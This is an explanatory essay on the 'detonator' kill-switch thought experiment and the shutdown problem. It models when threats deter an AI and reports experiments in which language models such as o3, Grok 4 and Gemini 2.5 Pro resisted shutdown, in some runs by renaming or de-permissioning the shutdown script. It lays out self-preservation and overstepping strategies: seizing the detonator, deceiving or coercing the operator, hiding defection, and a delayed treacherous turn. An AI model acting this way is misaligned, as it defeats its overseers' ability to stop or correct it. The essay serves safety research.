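# Threatening an AI with destruction: why it would seize the kill switch, and what indifference to being destroyed changes

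## What is the detonator scenario, and what is the kill switch in it for?

The detonator scenario is a thought experiment about whether people can keep a dangerous AI in check by standing ready to destroy it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published it in 2010. It involves a kill switch, a device that lets a person stop a machine at once. An ordinary machine such as a lathe can't plan around its kill switch, so the switch raises only engineering questions. Armstrong asked what happens when the machine can make plans that take the switch into account.

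### The scenario

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose makers do not fully know its motives. They would like it to cooperate with humanity, but if it won't, they want to be able to destroy it before it defects (stops cooperating and tries to take control). So they lay explosives and put an operator in a room with a finger on the detonator, ready to press it at the first hint of trouble.

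Armstrong points out that the AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the operator. It could disarm the explosives, stop the detonator from sending its signal, or fool the operator or lock them out so that they never set off the detonator. Armstrong thinks this would add only "a slight extra difficulty" for an extremely intelligent AI.

Armstrong told the story again that year in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. In this version, the observer is a sensible precaution for early AI, and will press the button if the AI tries to grab power. The AI learns of the arrangement and plans around it, either by hiding its intentions better or by seizing the detonation system first. It could also control the observer through physical force, psychological pressure or distraction.

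The AI can then choose cooperation, open defection or seizure first. Open defection means defecting without first dealing with the operator or the explosives. Seizure first means defecting with a plan that includes taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the operator. The possible outcomes are business as usual, control by the AI, an explosion, or a takeover that fails for some other reason. Seizure is an extra step that can itself go wrong, so in the post Armstrong adds one percentage point to the chance of failure.

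A later wiki entry, GreaterWrong's *Utility Indifference*, leaves out the operator and has the AI simply disarm explosives around its computer. The omission matters because the operator may be the easiest target. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* deals with an oracle AI, which is sealed in a box and can only answer questions in text. Such an AI could still try to persuade the person guarding it. Armstrong cites a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI and volunteers played its gatekeeper. Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five games, although each gatekeeper stood to win $10 by refusing. Five games for small stakes prove little, and opening a box is different from failing to press a button, but Yudkowsky had only human powers of persuasion and an AI might have greater ones.

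### Utility, expected utility and defection

Armstrong's AI acts on a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a numerical score for how much the AI values it. For an AI that makes paper clips, the score might be the number of clips in that outcome.

Most plans have more than one possible outcome, so the AI judges them by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. A plan with an even chance of producing a thousand clips or none has an expected utility of 500, so the AI will prefer it to a guaranteed 400.

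For this AI, defecting means to stop filling its orders and take over the steelworks. It could do this without hating anyone, if the steelworks yields more clips than the orders do. It can also care about the explosives without fearing death, because a wrecked AI makes no more clips and the AI therefore assigns a low value to an explosion.

### The threat use and the stopping use

People may want a kill switch to give the AI a reason to behave (the threat use) or to end its activity if it misbehaves (the stopping use). Similarly, a speed camera gives drivers a reason to slow down but can't stop a car as a roadblock can.

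One switch can both threaten the AI and stop it, so the two uses are easy to confuse, but either can exist without the other. A crate of sand that the AI mistakes for explosives works as a threat for as long as the AI believes in it, but it couldn't stop the AI. Real explosives that the AI has never heard of could stop it but give it no reason to behave. If the threat works, nobody ever presses the button, so the ability to stop the AI matters only after the threat has failed.

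In the scenario, the kill switch is meant both to encourage the AI to cooperate and to allow its destruction. Armstrong puts cooperation first and destruction second, but doesn't explicitly say that the explosives are meant to encourage cooperation. Armstrong's remedy is to make the AI indifferent to the explosion. The two purposes are explicitly distinguished in a later exchange under *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, a LessWrong post that announced the report. There, Armstrong conceded to a reader that indifference removes the explosives as a threat that keeps the AI well behaved, and leaves them "solely as a security for the human race".

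An AI that can reach the kill switch can defeat both its uses, as a threat and as a way to stop the AI, by disarming the explosives. A threat works by attaching a bad result to defection. If the AI can disarm the explosives first, that result follows only from defecting while they are armed, so the threat gives the AI a reason to disarm them. Unless disarming them is very risky, the threat gives it little reason to cooperate. The AI disarms the explosives and defects, and nothing happens when the operator presses the switch. The threat has then helped to make the switch useless for stopping the AI, since an AI with nothing to lose from an explosion would have had no motive to disarm the explosives.

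A working kill switch can also fail because nobody is willing to press it. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong notes that an AI might become so important to the economy or to society that people dare not turn it off, whatever it does. If the AI works this out, the switch is no threat to it.

### Why a bad score for defection is not enough

This setup seems roundabout. If people write the numbers the AI acts on, they could give defection a very low one and do without the operator.

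Armstrong agrees that they should, if they can. He writes that anyone who knew exactly what utility the AI attached to defection would want to set it to zero or minus infinity immediately. In the simple version of the story, which has only a handful of outcomes, one could set every utility to zero except that of business as usual. The explosives matter only when the AI's utility function and the meaning of "defection" are both too complicated for people to understand.

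A programmer would have to define defection at least as precisely as the rule that an oracle AI must stay in its box, and defection is a much broader notion. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* shows how complicated even the box rule is. "The AI" must cover exact copies of its code, slightly altered copies, other code that behaves similarly, and collections of smaller programs that together do what the AI would do. "Staying in" must allow waste heat to leave the box but forbid the AI to build a laser and blast its way out. The AI might even discover a new physics in which electrons do not exist, and conclude that rules about electrons no longer bind it.

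Teaching the AI by example avoids the need for definitions but creates another problem. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI as a factor in global risk, imagines a machine that has learned to value smiling human faces. While it is weak, it can produce them only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles, because those also satisfy its learned rule. The score looked right throughout development, so its makers had no occasion to notice the error.

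A reader of *AI indifference through utility manipulation* objected that people who can inspect the utility function can check whether it ranks good outcomes above bad ones, so they need no further device. The reader added that people who can't inspect it can't alter it either. Armstrong answered that knowing what a utility function is differs completely from knowing whether it will lead to outcomes people like. That seems right, since someone can read a chess program's scoring rule and still have no idea what move comes next. But the answer applies only if the AI has a utility function that someone can find and edit, and another commenter doubted that a general AI would keep its values in a separable piece of code.

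Defection is hard to define, which also explains much of the appeal of a kill switch. Nobody has to write a definition into the machine, because the operator watches the AI and decides whether it has defected. This makes the operator worth attacking, since an AI that can mislead the operator can change what counts as defection.

### Where the argument came from

In the report, Armstrong credits the point about seizure to Yudkowsky's chapter and a then-forthcoming paper on oracle AI.

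In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume from Oxford University Press, Yudkowsky argues that AI capability might jump suddenly, so a safety technique must work even if programmers cannot monitor or rewrite the AI against its will, or threaten it with superior military force. The technique also must not depend on programmers holding a "reward button", since a smarter AI could wrest the button from them. Armstrong's detonator threatens destruction instead of promising a reward, but it has the same weakness, because whoever controls the device controls the incentive. Yudkowsky concludes that the one indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt people. Armstrong starts from the case where nobody can be sure they have built such an AI.

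The oracle paper, published as *Thinking inside the box* by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines ways of controlling an AI that acts only by answering questions. The explosives appear in its shorter companion, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. They surround the AI's cage inside a concrete bunker, and a "willing gatekeeper" can trigger them. Armstrong lists them among physical restraints, as a way to stop the AI. Under a separate heading, on catching an AI in the early stages of dangerous behaviour and presumably terminating it, he writes that the risk of getting caught would push the AI along "more human-friendly paths". Here termination serves as a threat, and the threat gets more credit than in the 2010 report.

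The two positions are compatible if the value of a threat depends on how capable the AI is. The companion paper suggests this in its discussion of honeypots, tempting resources that the AI's keepers leave in forbidden places to see whether it will take them. Armstrong considers honeypots important for testing in early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap. The threat of destruction may likewise deter the AI less as it finds more ways to deal with the operator.

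### What the argument assumes

The step from "we can blow it up" to "it will seize the explosives" rests on four assumptions about the AI.

- It maximises expected utility. Armstrong calls a utility function the most likely design, and cites Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* for this. An AI that ran on habit or fixed rules might never compare a plan that disarms the explosives with a plan that does not.
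- It minds destruction, in the sense that an explosion gets a lower number than carrying on would. The threat needs this assumption as much as the seizure does. An AI that did not mind would have no reason to disarm anything, and no reason to behave on the detonator's account.
- It knows about the detonator. In *AI indifference through utility manipulation* Armstrong takes it as given that the AI will find out. If it did not, the explosives would keep their stopping use and have no threat use at all.
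- It can reach the explosives, the detonator or the operator at a tolerable risk. Here the argument leans hardest on the AI's being extremely intelligent, and intelligence does not overcome every obstacle. Armstrong himself recommends "dumb" precautions in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, on the ground that an AI might hack an advanced lock with a blinking light but could not kick down a wall without limbs. A wall gives the operator less protection, because someone who has to judge the AI's behaviour must see or hear something of what it does.

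## When does the threat deter, and when does it lead the AI to seize the explosives?

Whether the explosives deter an AI depends on how much it would gain from a takeover and how much harder the explosives make one. Armstrong's toy model of the scenario contains just enough numbers to calculate where deterrence fails.

### The payoffs

In the toy model, an operator who sees the AI defect presses a button. The button triggers a random event, which sets off the explosives with probability p. Armstrong's remedy requires the random event, but for the threat, p is only the reliability of the explosives.

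In Armstrong's illustrative figures, open defection has a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the explosives, and seizing the explosives first has a 2% chance. He puts no general numbers on how much the AI values each outcome, so this report adds to his model the scale in the table below and every threshold that follows from it. On that scale, control is worth 1 to the AI, failure and explosion are both worth 0, and cooperation is worth b, which is usually between 0 and 1. If an AI expects 1,000 paper clips from cooperating, 4,000 from being in control and none after a failure, its b is 0.25.

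| Plan | Chance of control (worth 1) | Chance of other failure (worth 0) | Chance of explosion (worth 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | b |
| Open defection | 0.99(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.99p | 0.99(1 − p) |
| Seizure first | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |

Open defection gives the AI control only if the explosives fail to go off and nothing else goes wrong. After a successful seizure, the explosives no longer threaten the AI, so p does not appear in the last row.

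### Where the threat changes the AI's choice

Let q0 be the AI's chance of taking over by open defection when there are no explosives, and q1 its chance of taking over if it seizes the explosives first. In Armstrong's model, q0 is 0.99 and q1 is 0.98.

Without explosives, the AI has no reason to take the extra step, and it defects if b is below q0. With explosives that almost always work, open defection is worth almost nothing, so the AI instead defects if b is below q1. The threat therefore turns a defector into a cooperator only if b lies between q1 and q0.

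With Armstrong's figures, the threat deters only an AI whose b is between 0.98 and 0.99. An AI whose b is 0.985 would defect without the explosives and cooperates because of them. If b is 0.995, the AI cooperates in either case. If b is 0.5, it defects in either case, and the explosives only change how it defects. They lower its chance of taking over by one percentage point, which is Armstrong's "slight extra difficulty."

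The table counts only what the AI gains, and the humans may lose much more than one percentage point from the change of plan. Armstrong's *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (2016) gives an example set in a small video-game world. A shopkeeper gives an agent hearts for bringing crystals. The agent could simply take hearts from the heart machine, so the shopkeeper builds a wall of ice around it and keeps a button that kills the agent, resets it and takes away many of its hearts. To reach some of the crystals, the agent needs a bow that can break ice, but the bow's arrows can also kill the shopkeeper. The agent could have cheated without hurting anyone before the shopkeeper took these precautions, but now its only effective way to get the most hearts is to kill the shopkeeper first.

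The threat works much better against a weak AI. If q0 is 0.6 and q1 is only 0.05, the AI has a fair chance against unprepared humans but almost none against the detonator, and the explosives deter it when b is between 0.05 and 0.6. Shulman (2010) argues more generally, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, that an AI less likely to win a conflict also has less motive to start one. On Shulman's account, the motive depends on how cooperation compares with both successful and failed aggression.

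The range of b for which the threat deters the AI narrows as the detonator gets easier to capture. If the AI must capture the detonator before carrying out the rest of its plan, q1 is q0 multiplied by the chance that the capture succeeds. In Armstrong's model that chance is about 99%. If it rises to 100%, q1 equals q0 and the threat deters no AI, whatever b is.

The explosives can deter even a very capable AI. An AI could have a 99% chance of overcoming all other human resistance, but only a 30% chance if it also had to deal with a very well-protected detonator. The explosives would then deter it whenever b was between 0.3 and 0.99. Armstrong's conclusion depends on the assumption that an AI able to overcome all other human resistance would easily overcome one operator and one device. That is plausible if the other resistance is formidable, but less so if q0 is high only because people have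 prepared nothing else.

We know very little about b. If the AI wants as many paper clips as possible, and seizing control would get it a million times as many as filling orders would, b is one millionth. Even the weak AI above would then prefer a 5% chance of seizing control to a lifetime of filling orders. If the AI wants only a few thousand clips and filling orders provides them, b is close to 1, so the AI has little to gain from a takeover.

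The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as one of the main unknowns in the second essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He compares an AI's best plan for going rogue with its best plan for not going rogue, and calls the value of the second plan the AI's "satisfaction", which corresponds to b. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guesses that b would be very close to zero for such AIs, because their values would hardly overlap with human ones. If so, explosives deter only an AI that has almost no chance of seizing them. People might try to raise b or lower q1, but that is a separate problem from how the threat works.

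### A harsher threat

So far, an explosion has been no worse for the AI than any other failure. Suppose instead that it is worth −k, where k is positive. If k is 10, an explosion is ten times as far below failure as control is above it. Suppose also that every failed seizure ends in an explosion, because the operator notices the attempt. Seizure first is then worth

q1 − (1 − q1)k

and the AI defects only if b is below that. In Armstrong's model with k = 10, this threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.78. The threat now deters any AI whose b is between 0.78 and 0.99, a range 21 times as wide as before.

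The same punishment has very little effect on a more capable AI. If q1 is 0.9999, the threshold is still about 0.999. The table compares four AIs, and Armstrong's figures appear only in the second and third columns of the row for his model.

| AI | q0 | q1 | Values of b at which the threat deters | The same with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Intermediate | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 |
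| Armstrong's model | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| Very capable | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 to 0.99995 | 0.9989 to 0.99995 |

The punishment deters less when the AI is less likely to suffer it, because the AI multiplies the punishment by that chance. To deter an AI whose b is 0.5, k must be more than 24 if q1 is 0.98, and more than 4,999 if q1 is 0.9999. If seizure were certain to succeed, no finite punishment would deter the AI.

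Nuclear deterrence has the same structure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, includes a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. The attacker gains V if the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability π, and otherwise suffers damage D. It loses I in either case. The strike is worthwhile if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Increasing D therefore does much to deter a strike when retaliation is likely, but little when π is close to 1. Likewise, threatening an AI with explosives does little to deter it from seizing them if it is very likely to succeed.

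Carlsmith reaches the same result without a formula. In one example, an employee could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with it. She has to think hard about what happens if she fails, while an AI that is almost sure to succeed can ignore that question. Carlsmith also considers a factor missing from the toy model, that the AI may dislike what it would have to do to gain power, such as lying. This could hold back an AI with only one route to power, but an AI with many routes can probably find one it doesn't mind.

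People also can't set k as they please. A paper-clip AI makes no clips after a large explosion, a small one or an ordinary unplugging, so its k is 0 however many explosives they lay. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that may even be indifferent to its own end, because it expects its programmers to replace it with another that has similar goals and will carry on the work.

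A harsher punishment can also backfire if the operator sometimes presses the button by mistake. In Armstrong's model, if b is 0.9, k is 10 and only defectors ever get blown up, cooperation is worth 0.9 to the AI and seizure 0.78, so it cooperates. If a cooperating AI has a 2% chance of getting blown up in error, cooperation is worth 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 10, or about 0.68, so the AI seizes the explosives. Both plans then carry the same 2% risk of an explosion, so making the explosion worse doesn't change which one the AI prefers. If mistakes were more likely than a failed seizure, a harsher punishment would give the AI a stronger reason to seize the explosives.

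In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026), an AI may have a motive to take over because humans might shut it down even if it cooperates. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step, and humans may shut it down at any step. If it values each step's reward 1% less than the one before, cooperation is worth 100 units to it when there is no risk of shutdown. A 1% risk at each step reduces this to about 50, and the AI would accept a penalty of up to 48.75 units for a takeover that removed the risk. A less patient AI, which discounts each step by 10% and faces a 10% risk, would accept a penalty of only about 3.7 units. One that discounts by 50% and faces a 50% risk would not take over even without a penalty, because the takeover uses up a step in which it could have earned a reward. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so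 these figures measure the AI's motive, not its chance of success.

### Hiding from the operator

Armstrong also expects the AI to respond with more deception. In the toy model the operator always notices an open defection, but more generally they notice it with probability d, so open defection is worth q0(1 − pd). The explosives are worthless if the operator never notices defection (d = 0) or if they never work (p = 0).

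Seizing the detonator first is the better way to defect if pd is more than 1 − q1/q0, which is about 1% with Armstrong's figures. A detonator that would stop even one open defection in 50 is therefore enough to make the AI seize it first. Making the system more reliable than that adds nothing to the threat, since the AI's best plan is still worth 0.98. It would still help to stop an AI that defected openly, as one indifferent to the explosion would.

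For the weak AI, the corresponding figure is about 92%, so reliability matters a great deal. If the explosives and the operator together would stop 80% of open defections, such a defection is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, more than the 0.05 the AI could expect from seizure. The threat then deters the AI only if b is above 0.12, and every lapse in the operator's attention raises that threshold.

Suppose the explosives always work and hiding has no drawback except the risk of being noticed. By the same calculation, the AI in Armstrong's model would rather hide than seize the explosives only if the operator had less than about a 1% chance of noticing. The weak AI would rather hide if that chance were below about 92%. An AI that is too weak to seize the detonator may therefore have a stronger reason to hide than one that could seize it easily.

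Concealment can also develop in an AI that never makes this calculation. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* describes a population of agents that change at random and get copied according to how well they please the shopkeeper. Some learn that a little rudeness towards other agents gets them crystals faster. The shopkeeper takes rudeness as a sign of trouble and shuts down any agent that is visibly rude. Polite agents survive but bring in fewer crystals, so the agents that spread are the ones whose rudeness the shopkeeper can't detect. An agent has to be able to hide before it develops a dangerous goal, because otherwise the shopkeeper would notice the danger and shut it down. Armstrong lists the assumptions the story needs, including that the shopkeeper cannot fully follow the agents' actions or motives. The argument shows how a kill switch could favour deceptive agents, but it doesn't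 establish how often this would happen.

### Waiting until seizure is easier

An AI that expects to become more capable has another reason to behave well for now. It may cooperate while it is weak and strike without warning once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". In the toy model, the AI's behaviour changes when q1 rises above b, even if b stays the same, and the operator may see no sign of the change coming.

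The prospect of a better chance later can restrain even an AI that the threat would not otherwise deter. If b is almost 0, the weak AI has almost nothing to lose by defecting. It can try to seize the detonator now, with a 5% chance of success, or wait until it is as capable as the AI in Armstrong's model. If it has an even chance of reaching that point with its goals intact, and gets nothing otherwise, waiting is worth half of 0.98, or 0.49, so it waits. Without the explosives, it would defect now, because open defection would be worth 0.6 now and only half of 0.99, or 0.495, later.

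In this example the explosives turn an immediate attempt with a 60% chance of success into a later one with an overall chance of 49%. They also give people time to discover the problem, but remove one way of discovering it. Without explosives, the AI would defect at once, and in the 40% of cases where it failed, people would learn that it had been willing to defect. That is a poor reason to do without explosives, since in the other 60% the AI would be in control. With explosives, the AI behaves just like one that is happy to cooperate while it waits, so its cooperation is no sign that it is safe. *A toy model of the treacherous turn* draws the same lesson about weak AIs.

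Waiting carries risks for the AI too. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training may alter the AI's goals, or that its developers may abandon it for another model. The AI would have to weigh this "goal decay" against its improving odds. In the example above, it should strike now only if it has less than about a 5% chance of getting through the wait intact. An AI whose q1 is already 0.98 and will never pass 0.99 has much less to gain by waiting, and should strike now unless that chance is above about 99%. The post suggests that the first AI to attempt a takeover might therefore be less capable than people tend to expect, and might act before it was ready. According to the post, this depends on fairly specific assumptions about how the AI reasons. For instance, if training changes the goals only slightly, the AI may accept the change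 in exchange for better odds.

Saklakov models the conflict between the AI and humans as a game in which each side knows what the other has to gain. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, the humans do best to shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack sooner. Saklakov finds no stable peace in that case. The game assumes that the humans know the AI's incentives, which they won't if the AI hides them well.

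Michaël Trazzi turned Armstrong's video-game world into a working program. For the first 100 steps, an arrow kills the shopkeeper half the time, and a miss carries a penalty equal to ten hearts. After that, an arrow always kills the shopkeeper. Trazzi trained an agent with a simple method that stores a value for each action in each situation. The agent learned to deliver goods for 100 steps, then kill the shopkeeper and take over the heart machine.

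Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this agent had memorised one exact sequence of moves and failed if it started from a different square. They then trained neural networks on a version with random starting positions, and made sure that killing the shopkeeper earned more reward once the agent had the stronger bow. The networks never learned to attack the shopkeeper on their own, because they stopped exploring once they had learned to deliver goods. When Ashcraft and colleagues rewarded the attack directly, using the stronger bow as a trigger, one network delivered goods and then attacked at the right time in 88 of 100 trials. So the networks could carry out the plan, but a higher reward was not enough to make them discover it by trial and error. An AI that can work out the consequences of its plans in advance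 would not need trial and error to find it.

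## Would an AI really resist being destroyed?

Armstrong's argument assumes that the AI does not want to be destroyed. Since 2008, theorists have offered general reasons to expect this. More recently, researchers have told language models to stop partway through a task and counted how often the models stopped.

### Survival as a means to other goals

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is self-protection. His talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It cannot play chess once it is turned off, so it assigns a very low utility to any action that lets someone turn it off. It would try to stop people from unplugging it, and would break into other machines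 to copy itself.

Bostrom (2012) makes a more guarded claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has an instrumental reason to survive. Bostrom expects this "under a fairly wide range of conditions" and only "to some degree". An AI whose only goal is to answer the question in front of it has no such reason once it has answered.

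Bostrom also points out that software can copy itself, so an AI may care more about keeping its goals than about any particular computer. An AI with a copy in another building would lose little in an explosion, so explosives would neither deter nor stop it.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI could likewise resist shutdown without anything resembling fear, so its motives are hard to infer from its behaviour.

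It is less clear how many goals would lead an AI to protect itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study an agent whose desires are picked at random. Gallow found that even this agent, if rational, leans towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. This tendency affects what to expect of AIs in general, but it can't settle what a particular AI will do when someone tries to use the kill switch.

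### Thornley's theorem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets out which assumptions lead an AI to resist shutdown. It considers an AI that knows people can shut it down and is able to interfere. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero lacks both that knowledge and that ability, so its goals don't affect whether it shuts down.

Suppose an AI has a shutdown button and can leave it alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, which is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Whichever option it picks, the AI expects to make 1,000 paper clips if it stays on and none if it shuts down. It can therefore expect 500 clips from leaving the button alone, 900 from trying to prevent a press and 100 from trying to cause one, so it will try to prevent a press.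 An AI that would rather be off than on will try to cause one.

For an AI that maximises expected utility, this is simple arithmetic. Thornley proved that the same result holds for any agent that meets six weaker conditions, whether or not it has a utility function:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each option by what it expects to do and get next.
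- It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, apart from the results.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.

An AI with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful AI will usually have a preference. Suppose an AI can discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one. Between two lives of equal length, it prefers the one with more facts. Pairing each of the six possible short lives with each of the six long ones gives 36 pairs. If the AI can compare any two prospects, and its preferences are consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs.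 For instance, if it doesn't care whether it gets a short life with three facts or a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to that same short life. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 pairs, and each preference is a reason to prevent or cause a button press.

The AI will even give up something it values to interfere with a shutdown. Thornley's third theorem concerns patience, the willingness to accept less now in exchange for more later. If a fact-finding AI would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will give up today's 50 to stop a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering tomorrow's 101. A more patient AI will give up more. An AI needs patience for long projects, so making it much less patient would make it less useful.

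In Armstrong's scenario, the operator presses the button only if the AI defects, whereas in Thornley's someone may press it even if the AI leaves it alone. A cooperating AI in Armstrong's scenario can therefore avoid the explosion without touching the detonator, so Thornley's theorem applies to it only if the operator sometimes presses the button by mistake.

The obvious condition to challenge is that the AI doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. People could train an AI to dislike interfering by rewarding it whenever it lets them press the button. Thornley doubts that this would work reliably. The AI might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training, and later build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Or it might dislike all interference, but not strongly enough to give up a much larger gain than any it saw in training.

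### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts most of Thornley's conditions for the sake of argument but doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from them. He asks whether an AI would keep going after people had asked it to stop, when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent).

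Thorstad objects that the argument that an AI would seek survival as a means to its goal considers only one goal at a time, and an AI may have many. Suppose an AI wants to finish a bridge and also wants to respect people's wishes. If people want it turned off, staying on serves the first goal but conflicts with the second. Whether it resists depends on how much weight each goal has, which Omohundro and Bostrom's general argument can't establish.

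Thorstad then describes a walk with his dog. The dog picks up something disgusting and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Thorstad distinguishes the dog's unconditional preference, which is to eat the thing, from its preference given that its owner has told it to drop it. Thornley's theorem uses the AI's preferences before anyone has asked it to do anything. A request could change those preferences in two ways.

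First, an urgent request to stop is evidence of danger, because people may have seen something the AI has missed. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the AI if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe, while shutdown is worth 0. If the AI thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, carrying on is worth about 9. If the request raises that chance to 5%, carrying on is worth −40.5, and the AI would rather stop. Thornley's conditions can all still hold in this case, and if they do, his theorem implies that the AI will try to get the button pressed.

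A request can also make an action count as obeying or defying someone. An AI that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between the two, even if both lead to the same result. This violates Thornley's condition that the AI doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button.

Neither effect would stop a paper-clip AI that cares only about clips. It assigns no negative value to a human catastrophe, so it learns from the request only that someone is about to press the button, which is a reason to hurry. So the disagreement is about how much the AI cares about what people want. Thornley thinks it will be hard to build an AI that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that his dog often disobeys him but will not eat him, and that an AI could likewise fall well short of perfect obedience and still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

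The dog is a favourable example because people have bred dogs to heed them for thousands of years, and the dog's owner could probably have taken the thing away by force. Thorstad would need to show that an AI's concern for people survives when it is strong enough to ignore them and has a lot to gain by doing so. Those who expect resistance would need to show that training is likely to produce an AI with very little concern for people, or concern that fails at the critical moment. Armstrong assumed only that the makers don't know which kind they have built.

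Thorstad also discusses a 2023 theorem with which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show that resistance is likely. They assume that training teaches an AI some reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and that all rules that fit the training equally well are equally likely. In a new situation, the AI can either shut down or go to one of several places that it can return to again and again. If the AI cares enough about the future, any rule that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the score for being off with the score for one of those places. Both rules fit the training equally well, so shutdown has at most an even chance, and its chance falls as the number of such places grows.

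Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible. He imagines finding someone's albino snake unattended. People who have learned not to steal will leave it alone, even if they have never seen an albino snake, and the many other things they could do with it hardly affect this. He argues that AIs also apply what they have learned to new cases, so one that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour an unfamiliar one. This is a strong objection to treating all the rules as equally likely, but it leaves open how well AIs learn to honour such requests in the first place. (Thornley would instead train AIs to have no preference between lives of different lengths, which Thorstad thinks would make them much less useful.)

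### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems, in an experiment that Thorstad describes. To get each new problem, a model had to run a certain command. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

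At this stage, the models had instructions to solve the problems but none to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task left resistance at 67%. Resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers told Grok 4 to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction."

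Thorstad notes that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model, and that the task involved no significant harm. An AI that resists shutdown to finish maths problems may not do so when continuing would lead to a catastrophe. But it's remarkable that Grok 4 ignored an explicit instruction about shutdown in most runs when only some maths problems were at stake.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They used a stricter test, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the others, it often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown script. When the researchers warned it in advance that it must comply, it complied in 84% of runs. In the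 rest, it sometimes tried to rename the script or remove the permission the script needed to run.

The researchers concluded from Gemini's written reasoning that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. Sometimes it ran no command, treating that as the way to accept the shutdown. So they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else and that it should keep running the command. It then complied in all 1,000 runs. The same instructions worked in all 500 runs with o3 and with another OpenAI model, o4-mini. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so this doesn't rule out rare resistance. The researchers didn't try these instructions with Grok 4.

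They then removed the conflict by asking for the shutdown after the models had submitted their answers. All three models complied every time, even with the original, unclear instructions. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the task as during it.

### Finishing a task or surviving

Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous, and that the experiment was weak evidence of a drive to survive. A commenter objected that the models had done what the theory predicts: they inferred that a shutdown would prevent them from reaching a goal, so they avoided it. The commenter argued that clear instructions stopped them only because current models have an even stronger tendency to follow instructions, and expects more training on long tasks to strengthen the tendency to avoid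 shutdown.

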